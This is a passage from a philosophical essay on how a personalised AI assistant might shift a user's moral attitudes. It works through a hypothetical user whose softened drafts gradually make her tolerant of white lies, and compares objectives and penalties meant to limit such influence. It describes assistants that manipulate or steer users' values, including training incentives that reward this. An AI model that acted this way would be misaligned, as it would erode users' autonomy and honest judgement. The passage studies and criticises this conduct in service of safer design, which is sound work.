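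Heathwood agrees that the man often gains nothing, but because such desires tend to fade once the parcel arrives, not because of the advertising. The theory counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it while he is getting what he wanted. The man may also have overspent, and so frustrated other desires. But Heathwood doesn't think an objectionable origin is enough to make a desire defective. If the man is delighted with the machine and can afford it, Heathwood thinks that it has made him better off, and that denying this would be paternalistic.

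Someone might reply that the man doesn't *really* want it. Heathwood says he can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. Satisfying such a desire may leave the person worse off overall, and his theory can explain this without looking at the desire's history.

Part of this carries over to morality. Marta's new attitude would be no worse if her friend had argued with her only to win a bet. The point about conflict also carries over. Suppose Ana approves of her own white lies but is furious when a colleague praises her work insincerely. Her new attitude conflicts with the rest of her moral outlook, and we can see this without knowing where the attitude came from. An assistant that noticed the conflict could help her think about it. It could also remove the conflict by softening her view of her colleague, and nothing in Heathwood's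 test would count against that.

His account of harm is harder to apply to Ana. A man who drinks from a polluted river satisfies his thirst and then falls ill, and the desires his illness frustrates show what was wrong with drinking. Ana may never suffer comparable harm. If her white lies do damage, much of it falls on her friend, who keeps writing plays that bore people.

Heathwood can also appeal to moral standards separate from his theory of welfare. He considers a terrorist who wants above all to see children suffer, and who gets what he wants. His theory implies that the terrorist is doing well. Heathwood accepts this because a theory of welfare implies nothing by itself about what we morally ought to do, so we can still say that the man is wicked and that we ought to stop him. He doesn't need to worry about where desires come from because he judges morality, virtue and dignity separately.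 The simple subjectivist, however, makes moral truth itself depend on the attitude whose origin is in question. If she also ignores that attitude's history, she has no other moral standard by which to say that something went wrong with Ana.

### The regress

Adopting one of the four criteria, such as Christman's, would not solve the subjectivist's problem. "It is wrong to change someone's standards by a process she would resist" is itself a moral claim, so on the simple theory, whether it is true when Ana says it depends on an attitude that the assistant can change. Adding another standard to protect that attitude only gives the assistant something else to change, as with her objection to being changed.

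In practice, the series of standards stops after two or three steps, because hardly anyone has moral attitudes about ways of changing her attitudes about ways of changing her attitudes. The trouble is that an assistant can influence the attitude at which the series stops, as Gretel's psychologist did with only one extra step.

Lang approaches the difficulty from the designer's side, asking whether a personalised adviser could take even its theory of how values change from its user. If it did, the user might revise that theory, and the adviser would have to decide whether the revision was valid. If it accepted the revision, it would give up the authority it had used to make that decision.

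Suppose that in March Ana accepts only changes of mind that come from argument. By June she says that people can learn as well from habit as from argument, and she wants her assistant to accept changes that come from either. If habit led her to this view, her old rule excludes it and her new rule allows it, and the assistant has to choose between them. If an argument led her to it, possibly a good one, her old rule allows the new one. The assistant then has no ground for questioning a change that comes from habits formed over months of softened drafts, though the old rule would have excluded that change.

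### Three ways of stopping it

One reply is to fix the standard before the influence starts. When Ana installs the assistant, she could write down that she is willing to be moved by argument and experience but not by repetition. This is more attractive than fixing her moral attitudes, since she could still come to approve of white lies the way Marta did. But what she writes down may still reflect an earlier assistant's influence, and her views about good influence might also improve. Someone who trusts only argument may learn from an illness in the family that she has been giving feelings too little weight, and a standard fixed earlier would stop her assistant from taking this seriously. The law doesn't usually hold people to their earlier choices in this way. Lang notes that it lets them revise wills and advance directives and withdraw consent.

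Another reply is to test whether the new attitude survives scrutiny. Ana might spend a month without the assistant, read the record of her drafts, and talk to people who still think that white lies are wrong. If she changed her mind back, that would be evidence against the influence. This test would expose shallow changes and give her information that she ought to have anyway. It is much less useful for deep changes, because the assistant has already changed the person doing the scrutinising, and the more thoroughly it has changed her, the better the attitude will hold up. A good change may also be fragile, since Marta, for example, might lose her nerve after one dinner with a strict mother.

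The remaining reply is to accept a standard that doesn't depend on the user. We could say that an assistant must not deceive people, exploit their tiredness or hide a pattern from them, even if they come to approve of this. A moral realist can easily say so. I think a subjectivist can also accept more of this reply than it first appears, although doing so seems to abandon her position. Whether an influence involved false statements or inhibited reflection is a psychological question, and Ana's approval doesn't change the answer. Attitudes matter only when we ask whether such influence is wrong. To answer that, the subjectivist can rely on her own disapproval or the developer's, since the simple theory never required her to judge by Ana's attitudes.

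She gives up the idea that the user's attitudes settle everything. She has to defend the rule to Ana as something the developer insists on, and Ana may sincerely call it wrong and, on this theory, be right. That is a real drawback for someone drawn to personalised alignment because she didn't want to impose values on users. It seems smaller to me than the drawbacks of the alternatives, because the rule restricts only the assistant's methods and leaves Ana free to reach any view of white lies.

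### A coding rule for real conversations

Sharma and colleagues wrote instructions for a language model to identify distorted value judgements in transcripts of Claude.ai conversations. The instructions assume that people naturally learn and refine their values through reflection and dialogue, so a changed value isn't enough to count as distortion. A conversation counts as actual distortion only if it contains concrete evidence that the user took on a value or moral stance from the exchange and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. If the evidence is unclear, the answer is "unknown".

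The instructions also list what does not count. The list includes genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her values. It also includes values clarification, in which she finds words for something she already held. The other cases listed are trying out a viewpoint without adopting it, changing one's view after a factual correction, and regretting an action only because it turned out badly.

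The demand for regret is the criterion of later endorsement stated negatively, so if the transcripts showed Ana and Marta each embracing her new view, the rule would treat both changes as learning. The signs meant to help with harder cases don't distinguish the two changes either. One sign of healthy development is that the user says "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". Marta might well tell her friend "you convinced me", since good arguments convince people, and Ana, who has never had an argument about white lies with her assistant, would say that she decided. Another sign is a feeling of clarity or relief, but giving up a demanding standard is a relief whatever the reason.

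The rule could also classify moral learning as manipulation. Someone might change her mind for good reasons, then come under pressure from her family and blame the chatbot for talking her into it, and her regret would meet the definition of manipulation.

Graders use a separate set of instructions to assess the *potential* for distortion. They do not count cases where the AI mainly validates value judgements that the user has already expressed, only those where it goes further, for example by making confident moral judgements of its own about other people. This is reasonable if the danger is that an AI will replace a user's values with its own. But it leaves another gap, because experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which just takes someone's side can make her surer that she was right. Ana's drafts would mostly fall under a different heading, actions which may not express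 her values, which covers personal messages that an AI writes without much input from the user.

Sharma and colleagues' rule is still reasonable for counting cases from single transcripts, because requiring explicit regret will produce few false alarms. An assistant deciding how to treat its own user would need a test that can also recognise a change the user is happy with.

### Advisers that reason with the user

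Lang's proposal is meant for that situation. He calls its central difficulty the "Anchoring Problem". A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, but then it resists real changes in her values. It can instead "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she now says she values, but then it indulges whims and excuses.

Lang's adviser keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the second. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals and she replies that they aren't hers. Lang sees three possible explanations. The models may have been wrong about her all along, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them and be making excuses. Saying that she never held the ideal suggests a mistake in the models, while saying that she no longer holds it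 suggests a change in her values. Excuses are harder to detect because they can sound like either.

To tell these apart, the adviser questions her in what Lang calls "co-reasoning". It asks what she used to believe, what she felt when she heard the advice, and why this demand is too much when she has met similar ones. Each must give the other reasons. She has to show only that her new values are now her own, not that they are correct, and the burden of proof is heavier if the change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. The adviser can't veto her decision, but it can decline to update its models until she has given some support for the decision. Lang thinks that taking an active part will protect her from "value hijacking", in which the adviser takes over her values.

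This would probably work well for Marta. Her change was fairly sudden, so the adviser would question her, and she would have a good deal to say. Ana would face less questioning than Marta, when she should face more. Suppose her disapproval of white lies falls steadily from 8 to 2 on a ten-point scale over a year, or half a point a month. If the adviser asks questions only when it sees a fall of more than one point since its last monthly update, it will never question her. If it compared her with a stored record of where she began, it would question her in the third month, when she had fallen by one and a half points. Lang could easily add this, since he already wants his adviser to compare patterns of behaviour over time and confront users with discrepancies. But the burden of proof would then have to depend on the total change as well as its speed.

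More seriously, the list of explanations omits the possibility that the adviser caused the change. Lang discusses that possibility separately as the "Interference Problem". He acknowledges that people tend to give machines too much authority, that someone may accept a false description of herself, and that the description may then come true. He thinks the risk is greatest for isolated and impressionable people who consult the adviser constantly.

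He considers this problem more manageable than anchoring. Some influence is unavoidable, since an adviser that had none would be useless. The adviser can be "influentially conservative" by default, using plain text and stating facts in ways that bias users as little as possible, and users can choose a different style. Advertisers, politicians and relatives already influence us, and their influence, unlike the adviser's, doesn't grow out of our own commitments or depend on our consent and oversight.

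The conservative default seems sensible. The appeal to consent is weaker, because of Gretel. If Ana's assistant has made her more trusting, it is partly responsible for her choice of a more forceful style. Co-reasoning also has the assistant investigate a change it is suspected of causing. If it asks Ana whether her new tolerance is genuine, it will interpret her answer using its own model of her, and its questions may influence her too. "You lived up to this before, so what is different now?" is a fair question, but it also pressures her to go back. A human friend who suspected that he had talked her into something might suggest that she speak to someone else.

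Lang emphasises personalisation, but he concludes that an adviser can't be neutral about how values change or what counts as self-deception, because it can't take its method for vetting changes from the user without undermining itself. Its designers have to settle these questions. Their answers give the adviser a standard that doesn't depend on the user, though it governs only how the adviser treats changes to her values.

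### The developers' own rules

The companies that make the assistants have taken a similar approach. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion only where they are accurate and relevant. It also suggests, as a test, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering.

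Anthropic's rule is mostly about how the assistant influences people, so it resembles the criterion of inspectable reasons. Its disclosure test is similar to Christman's condition, except that the assistant applies it. OpenAI's rule is more about whose purposes the influence serves. The difference matters for Ana because her assistant may have no agenda beyond pleasing her. OpenAI's separate rule against sycophancy covers some of what the assistant did, but offering someone a gentler draft isn't obviously flattery.

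OpenAI and Anthropic both ban manipulation whether or not the user approves of it. OpenAI also tells its assistant to present a range of views on most moral questions without taking a side, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Anthropic gives the user's attitudes a larger role on dependence, treating reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Ana is content, so she might well endorse her own reliance.

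The disclosure test is the most promising of these rules for her case, but its value depends largely on what the assistant would have to disclose. The assistant could comfortably tell her about any single draft, since suggesting softer wording is an ordinary service. To apply the test to the whole year, it would have to record how often she rewrote its drafts, notice that she had stopped, and show her the record without waiting for her to ask.

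## Choosing which of the user's attitudes the assistant should serve

Rules against manipulation limit how an assistant may change Ana, but they don't determine which of her attitudes it should serve while she is changing. It could follow the standards she had in March, the ones she has today, or the ones she would have had without an assistant. A developer must choose, because a training score has to be based on someone's attitudes at a particular time.

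### Satisfying attitudes or creating satisfied ones

John Rawls objected that theories which value the satisfaction of desires would have us give up any conviction or loyalty if new ones promised more satisfaction overall. In 1989 Brian Barry replied that this follows only if the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible, and that we could instead care about people getting what they already want. Philosophers now distinguish proactive views, on which giving someone a new desire and satisfying it benefits her, from reactive views, on which it doesn't.

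The distinction carries over to moral attitudes. Suppose Ana scores what her assistant does with each message, and gives zero to leaving her to write it herself. Her scores depend on whether she has her old, strict view of white lies or the lenient one:

| | She writes it herself | Honest draft | Softened draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Ana | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| Lenient Ana | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose also that softened drafts gradually turn Ana from strict to lenient, while honest drafts leave her strict. On a proactive view, the assistant can serve Ana by making her lenient, because she will then get messages that she scores at 8 instead of 4. On a reactive view, the approval she would give once lenient is no reason to make her lenient. The assistant can go only by her present attitudes, and by those a softened draft scores −6.

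Derek Parfit's example of a drug supports the reactive view. The drug's only effect is to make you wake up every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which you can satisfy at once. Giving you the drug would create a long series of satisfied desires, but few people would call it a favour. The proactive view is more plausible for hobbies, since introducing a friend to one she comes to love seems to do her good.

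A reactive view can still support changing someone who already wants to change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. If Ana had wanted in March to be easier on people, helping her change would have served an attitude she already had.

The reactive view also protects Ana only until her attitude changes. Once she is lenient, she approves of softened drafts. An assistant that wrongly made her lenient in the spring would therefore, on this view, be serving her correctly by softening her drafts in the autumn. Telling the assistant to ignore any attitude whose existence depends on its own choice would not prevent this, because by the autumn her leniency exists whatever the assistant chooses next.

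### Attitudes that change over time

*The Desire Machine*, a paper about well-being, presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If we judge a change of desire by the desires a person had before it, almost every change is a mistake, because people who stop wanting something are less likely to bring it about. By that standard, we should never have given up our childhood desires. If we judge by the desires the person has afterwards, desires that are easy to satisfy are better than difficult ones, and the best are desires for whatever is going to happen anyway. The ideal would be a machine that altered her brain so that she wanted everything that happens, although she would then have no motive to do anything. The moral counterpart of this machine is an assistant that gets Ana to approve of every message it writes.

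Requiring new desires to cohere with the old ones would rule out the machine, but the paper points out that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones she had at five. It proposes instead that some things are more fitting to desire than others, and acknowledges that this departs from pure subjectivism. A simple subjectivist about morality would have to depart from it just as far to say that approving of honesty is more fitting than approving of white lies.

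Pettigrew proposes a compromise between the different times. One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. At present conservation would suit her better. But police work would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew would have her score each option by a weighted average of her past, present and future values:

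U = w<sub>past</sub>·U<sub>past</sub> + w<sub>present</sub>·U<sub>present</sub> + w<sub>future</sub>·U<sub>future</sub>

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew compares a person to a corporate body made up of selves with different values. The weights on these selves add up to 1, and the second half of his book is about how to set them.

For Ana, we can leave out the past and let w be the weight on her attitudes in March, with the rest on her attitudes a year later. If the assistant writes honest drafts, she stays strict and the weighted average is 4. If it softens them, her attitudes change. Her March self scores that outcome at −6 and her later self at 8, so the average is 8 − 14w. Softening the drafts therefore has the higher average when w is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. With equal weights, honest drafts average 4 and softened drafts average 1.

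Averaging therefore weakens the case for changing Ana, but the assistant still influences which later self is included in the average. If it could make her so fond of softened drafts that she scored them at 20, changing her would come out ahead even with equal weights. The method also needs a common scale for different selves, a problem the book discusses in a separate chapter. Finally, Pettigrew's theory is about people choosing for themselves, so even if Aneri is entitled to take a job that will change her values, it doesn't follow that someone else may change them for her.

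### Five objectives that try to allow for change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in a framework that lets a person's scoring change. We have already described the real-time, final and myopic objectives. The other five are different attempts to allow for change. As before, r(a, θ) is a user's score for action a in cognitive state θ, and her successive states are θ₁, θ₂ and so on.

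The *initial reward* objective scores everything by the attitudes she starts with:

r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₁) + r(a₃, θ₁) + …

Scoring the assistant by Ana's initial attitudes is meant to remove its incentive to change her, since her later attitudes don't affect the score. By her attitudes in March, it earns 4 for each honest draft and loses 6 for each softened one, so it writes honestly. But if she had installed it a year later, it would soften her messages permanently. This rule can also lock in her initial attitudes. Suppose a friend's illness makes Ana more lenient, and she starts rewriting honest drafts as kind ones. The assistant would then score higher if it could persuade her to return to her earlier scruple, because more of her messages would be honest. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie endorses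 unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them.

More surprisingly, serving someone's initial attitudes can turn him against them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. If it does, he will hate the life and score each further step as a poet at −10. The assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there if it is judged by his initial attitudes, so the best policy changes him although it gets no credit for the change. Similarly, if the assistant helps Ana tell every friend exactly what she thinks of his play, she may lose enough friends to become bitter about honesty.

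The *natural shifts* objective tries to avoid lock-in by using the attitudes she would have had without the assistant. Since nobody knows exactly what those would be, it averages over the possibilities:

Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | no assistant) · r(a<sub>t</sub>, θ)

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana would have become lenient by next spring anyway. A softened draft then scores 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 8 = −1.8 and an honest one 3.4, so the assistant stays honest. Above 62.5 per cent, softening scores higher. That seems reasonable if Ana has changed. But if the chance was 70 per cent and she stays strict, the formula still favours drafts that she objects to. It also leaves out the value of helping her reach a better view than she would have reached by herself. The formula does not help Derek either. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant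 still has reason to push him.

*Constrained real-time reward* scores each action by the attitudes she has at the time but doesn't let the assistant affect how they develop:

maximise r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + … subject to P(θ₁, θ₂, … | assistant) = P(θ₁, θ₂, … | no assistant)

This constraint rules out the softened drafts that changed Ana. It would probably rule out the honest ones too, because its two sides differ even if having those drafts only raises the chance that she is still strict at Christmas from 70 to 71 per cent. The assistant also couldn't tell her anything that might affect her moral views, however true or welcome. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

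With *privileged reward*, the developer picks one cognitive state, θ*, as the right one to judge by:

r(a₁, θ*) + r(a₂, θ*) + r(a₃, θ*) + …

Proposals to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly are of this kind. The objective works well if the developer chooses θ* well. If θ* is strict, the assistant writes honestly, and if θ* is lenient, it softens what it writes from the first message, whatever Ana says. Either way, the formula gives her actual attitudes no weight. The assistant may also drive her away from θ* while serving it, as Derek's assistant did.

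The last objective, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing between her possible states. It requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable", which means that every state she could reach would score it at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[r(a₁, θ) + r(a₂, θ) + … | policy] ≥ E[r(a₁, θ) + r(a₂, θ) + … | no assistant], for every θ

It then looks for a Pareto efficient policy among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy does better by one state's scores without doing worse by another's. Three honest drafts total 12 by strict Ana's scores and 6 by lenient Ana's, so they pass. Three softened drafts total −18 by strict Ana's scores, so they fail.

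However, two honest drafts and one softened draft total 2 on one set of scores and 12 on the other. This mixture also passes, and neither policy beats the other on both sets. The objective therefore allows the assistant to write a white lie in one of every three drafts, as long as the honest drafts make up for it, and enough of those lies might still change her.

Critics usually say the objective is too cautious. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so the objective would often recommend it. That doesn't follow automatically. In the example, honest drafts score higher than doing nothing on both of Ana's sets of scores. But suppose the assistant could also bring about a third version of Ana, who resents machine-written messages and scores every draft at −1. Then only doing nothing would pass. The more ways an assistant could change its user,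 the more possible versions of the user can rule out a policy. Doing nothing is also the only policy that passes in the cases of Bob and his conspiracy theories and Diana and her digital trainer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suspect that no objective is the right one when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the question. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would fail with real users. For example, honest drafts were the best policy for strict Ana under initial reward, and problems arose only with an illness or a loss of friends.

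### How the objectives compare with versions of subjectivism

Some of these objectives look like versions of subjectivism written out as formulas. The resemblance is only partial:

| Objective | Nearest version | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Rigidified to March | Maximising the March scores can change Ana |
| Natural shifts | None | She may never have held the attitudes it uses |
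| Constrained real-time | Simple subjectivism | The theory contains no ban on influence |
| Privileged | Ideal adviser or ideal observer | She may be unable to reach the ideal state |
| ParetoUD | None | Attitudes she merely might have get a veto |

Unlike the dated theory, natural shifts reward allows for changes of mind that would have happened anyway. But it is hard to see why a subjectivist should think that the attitudes Ana would have had if things had gone differently make anything true for her as she actually is.

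Privileged reward also differs from idealised attitudes for a technical reason. Carroll and colleagues consider only cognitive states that a person could reach under some policy. Nobody can be fully informed about everything relevant, so their model doesn't include the ideal adviser's cognitive state. They accept that including such states would require further moral judgements.

A deeper difference is that the objectives add up scores. When strict Ana says that lying to a friend is wrong, she doesn't mean that two honest messages would make up for it. A developer could represent her prohibition by scoring each lie at minus a million. But if the assistant had even one chance in 100,000 of mistaking a lie for an honest draft, the expected loss on each message would be 10. That is more than the 4 that an honest draft scores, so the assistant would get the highest expected score by writing nothing.

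The formulas also leave out Ana's disapproval of being changed. In this framework she scores actions, so she can object to a softened draft but not directly to becoming someone who likes it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score transitions from one cognitive state to another. Under initial reward, strict Ana could then penalize being worn down heavily, and being persuaded by a good argument less or not at all. This would help less under real-time or final reward, because lenient Ana might score the same transition as an improvement.

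### Remedies that limit influence

Developers can try to limit an assistant's influence without first deciding which objective is correct. The simplest way is to make the value model update faster. In the simple version of Tomašev's model, raising the learning rate λ from 0.1 to 0.4 would move the point where Ana and her assistant meet from 5 to 6.8, closer to where she started.

A model of Ana that updates quickly helps when the assistant changes her attitudes because its information about her is wrong or out of date. It doesn't help when training rewards the assistant for changing her, because the model would record each change as it happened. Retraining the model more often may not undo lock-in either. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will ask it to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

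A different approach is to penalise the influence directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for recommenders. They trained a neural network on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop. Before deploying a new recommender, a developer could then simulate the same users' choices under it, step by step. The method compares the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", which might be no change at all or the change to expect if the system recommended items at random. If x<sub>t</sub> is the item a user chooses at step t, u<sub>t</sub> her preferences under the new recommender and u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> her preferences under the safe shift, the difference is

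D = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[x<sub>t</sub>·u<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>·u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>]

Each product is the item's value under one set of preferences. If we replace the products with Ana's scores, each softened draft she receives after her change adds 8 − (−6) = 14 to D, so the penalty grows quickly.

The tests used only simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed their preferences towards a single point, and one trained only for the next click did so less. On the researchers' measure, the long-term system scored 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which scored 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. Predictions from the learned model were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. But the researchers assumed that they knew how people's choices depend on their preferences. That is a large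 assumption to make about an assistant's user, who may press send only because she is in a hurry.

The formula also fails to capture some changes. D is positive when people like what they get more than they would have under the safe shift. Derek ends up hating the life his assistant pushes him into, so his D is negative and a penalty based on it would not discourage the push. The researchers say developers could substitute another measure of distance.

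*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing the reward for changing someone instead of penalising the change. The developer draws a causal diagram and marks as "delicate" the part of the world that the system should not try to control, here Ana's moral standards. A softened draft might raise her approval because it reads pleasantly or because it makes her more lenient, but only the first effect counts towards the draft's score. The developer calculates that score by simulating how much the draft would raise her approval, compared with a default action, if her standards had taken their natural course.

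This is close to the earlier test for separating selection from side effects. If notes calling a lie kind raise Ana's approval only by making her more lenient, training no longer favours them. If she also enjoys being called kind, training still favours them, and she may become lenient as a side effect. The method also requires separating her standards from everything else that affects her approval, and it isn't obvious whether her growing habit of thinking of a small lie as kindness counts as part of her standards.

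Kanwal and Tran propose controlling the whole course of a person's preferences. The assistant would try to improve her wellbeing, as far as it can estimate it, within several limits. One limit, *bounded influence*, compares her expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

Here d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ over time must stay below a budget B, and Δ must never exceed a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>. This maximum limits how far she may be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

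This helps Ana because it catches slow changes that a month-by-month comparison would miss. If her disapproval falls by half a point a month while the baseline stays at 8, and δ<sub>max</sub> is 1, the assistant reaches its limit after two months. However, Δ can miss large changes because it compares expected values. If an assistant were equally likely to raise Ana's disapproval to 10 or lower it to 6, the expected value would stay at 8 and neither change would count toward the limit.

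Their other limits include not making factual errors worse, which would rule out telling Ana falsely that nearly everyone prefers a kind lie. Another requires that she endorse what happened, judged by her preferences at the end, which lenient Ana would easily do. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline open. A strict budget would protect a user's prejudice as well as Ana's honesty, and they warn that comparison with no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

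### Estimating Ana without the assistant

The penalty, the path-specific objective and the influence budget all need an estimate of how Ana would have developed without the assistant. A faster value model can run without this estimate, but then nobody could tell whether the model had reduced the assistant's influence on her.

A randomised trial would provide part of the answer. Suppose a company gives the assistant to half of its applicants and makes the rest wait a year. If disapproval of white lies falls by an average of 3 points among those with the assistant and 1 point among those waiting, the assistant has probably lowered it by about 2 points on average. A developer or regulator could use that estimate to judge the product, but we still wouldn't know how much of Ana's 6-point fall is due to her assistant, since her disapproval might have fallen 5 points anyway, or not at all. The trial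 may also underestimate the effect, because people on the waiting list will receive messages that other people's assistants have softened.

To learn about Ana in particular, we would do better to start with records from before she installed the assistant than to take it away for a month. The chatbots in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues had effects that were still large after two weeks, so during a month without drafts we would be observing an Ana whom the assistant had already changed. Using the earlier records would still require someone to extrapolate through a year in which her friend may have fallen ill.

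A predictive model like the one for recommenders could do the extrapolating. But it learns from people who have used a system, and it has to predict what would happen under histories that are not in its data. Carroll, Dragan and their colleagues hope that data collected under many different recommenders would make this easier. They use a recommender that picks at random to stand in for having no system. This is also hard to adapt to an assistant, because one that wrote random messages would not show how Ana lives without an assistant.

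"Without the assistant" is ambiguous, because Ana might instead write her own messages, ask her sister, or install a rival product that also softens drafts. Compared with the rival, her assistant may have almost no influence, although both products would have made her lenient. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for teaching it might be a human tutor. The developer of a personal assistant would have an interest in choosing a baseline that made its product look harmless.

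### How stable are moral answers?

All of these methods also depend on knowing what someone's attitudes are at a given moment, and people don't always give the same answer to the same moral question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this variation. Participants repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people took part in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in varying order and layout so that people would not recognise them.

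Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most stable when nearly everything favoured one patient.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then sorted people by whether each person's answers and models were more or less stable than the median. Models trained to predict an individual's choices did worst for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects. With one method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also tended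 to get worse as time passed after training.

Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. An assistant should follow the change if they had learned something and ignore it if they were tired, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal the reason. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over days, and Ana may be steadier about white lies than they were about allocating kidneys. Still, they had no AI adviser, so this much variation can occur without one.

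Noise of this size makes it harder to tell whether Ana's standard has changed. Suppose we ask her the same question twice, a year apart, and she gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time. Even if her standard stays the same, her two answers will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If she gives her usual answer 94 per cent of the time, they will differ about 11 per cent of the time. In the 80 per cent case, an assistant that took a single answer from March as its permanent standard would have a one in five chance of starting from the wrong one.

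Noise also limits how fast a value model should update. If Ana's ratings scatter around a fixed standard with a standard deviation of 2 points, a running average will typically be off by about 0.5 points with λ = 0.1 and about 1 point with λ = 0.4. The faster model reflects real changes sooner, but it also registers more of her bad days as changes of mind, and the assistant then pulls her towards those mistaken estimates.

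Repeating the question reduces the chance of a false alarm, from 32 to about 11 per cent if someone asks Ana five times in March and five times a year later and takes the majority answer each time. This assumes that her answers are independent and that being asked doesn't affect them. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research showing that people's preferences depend partly on how the question describes the options. An assistant that asks Ana whether she would spare a friend's feelings may get a different answer from one that asks whether she would lie to him.
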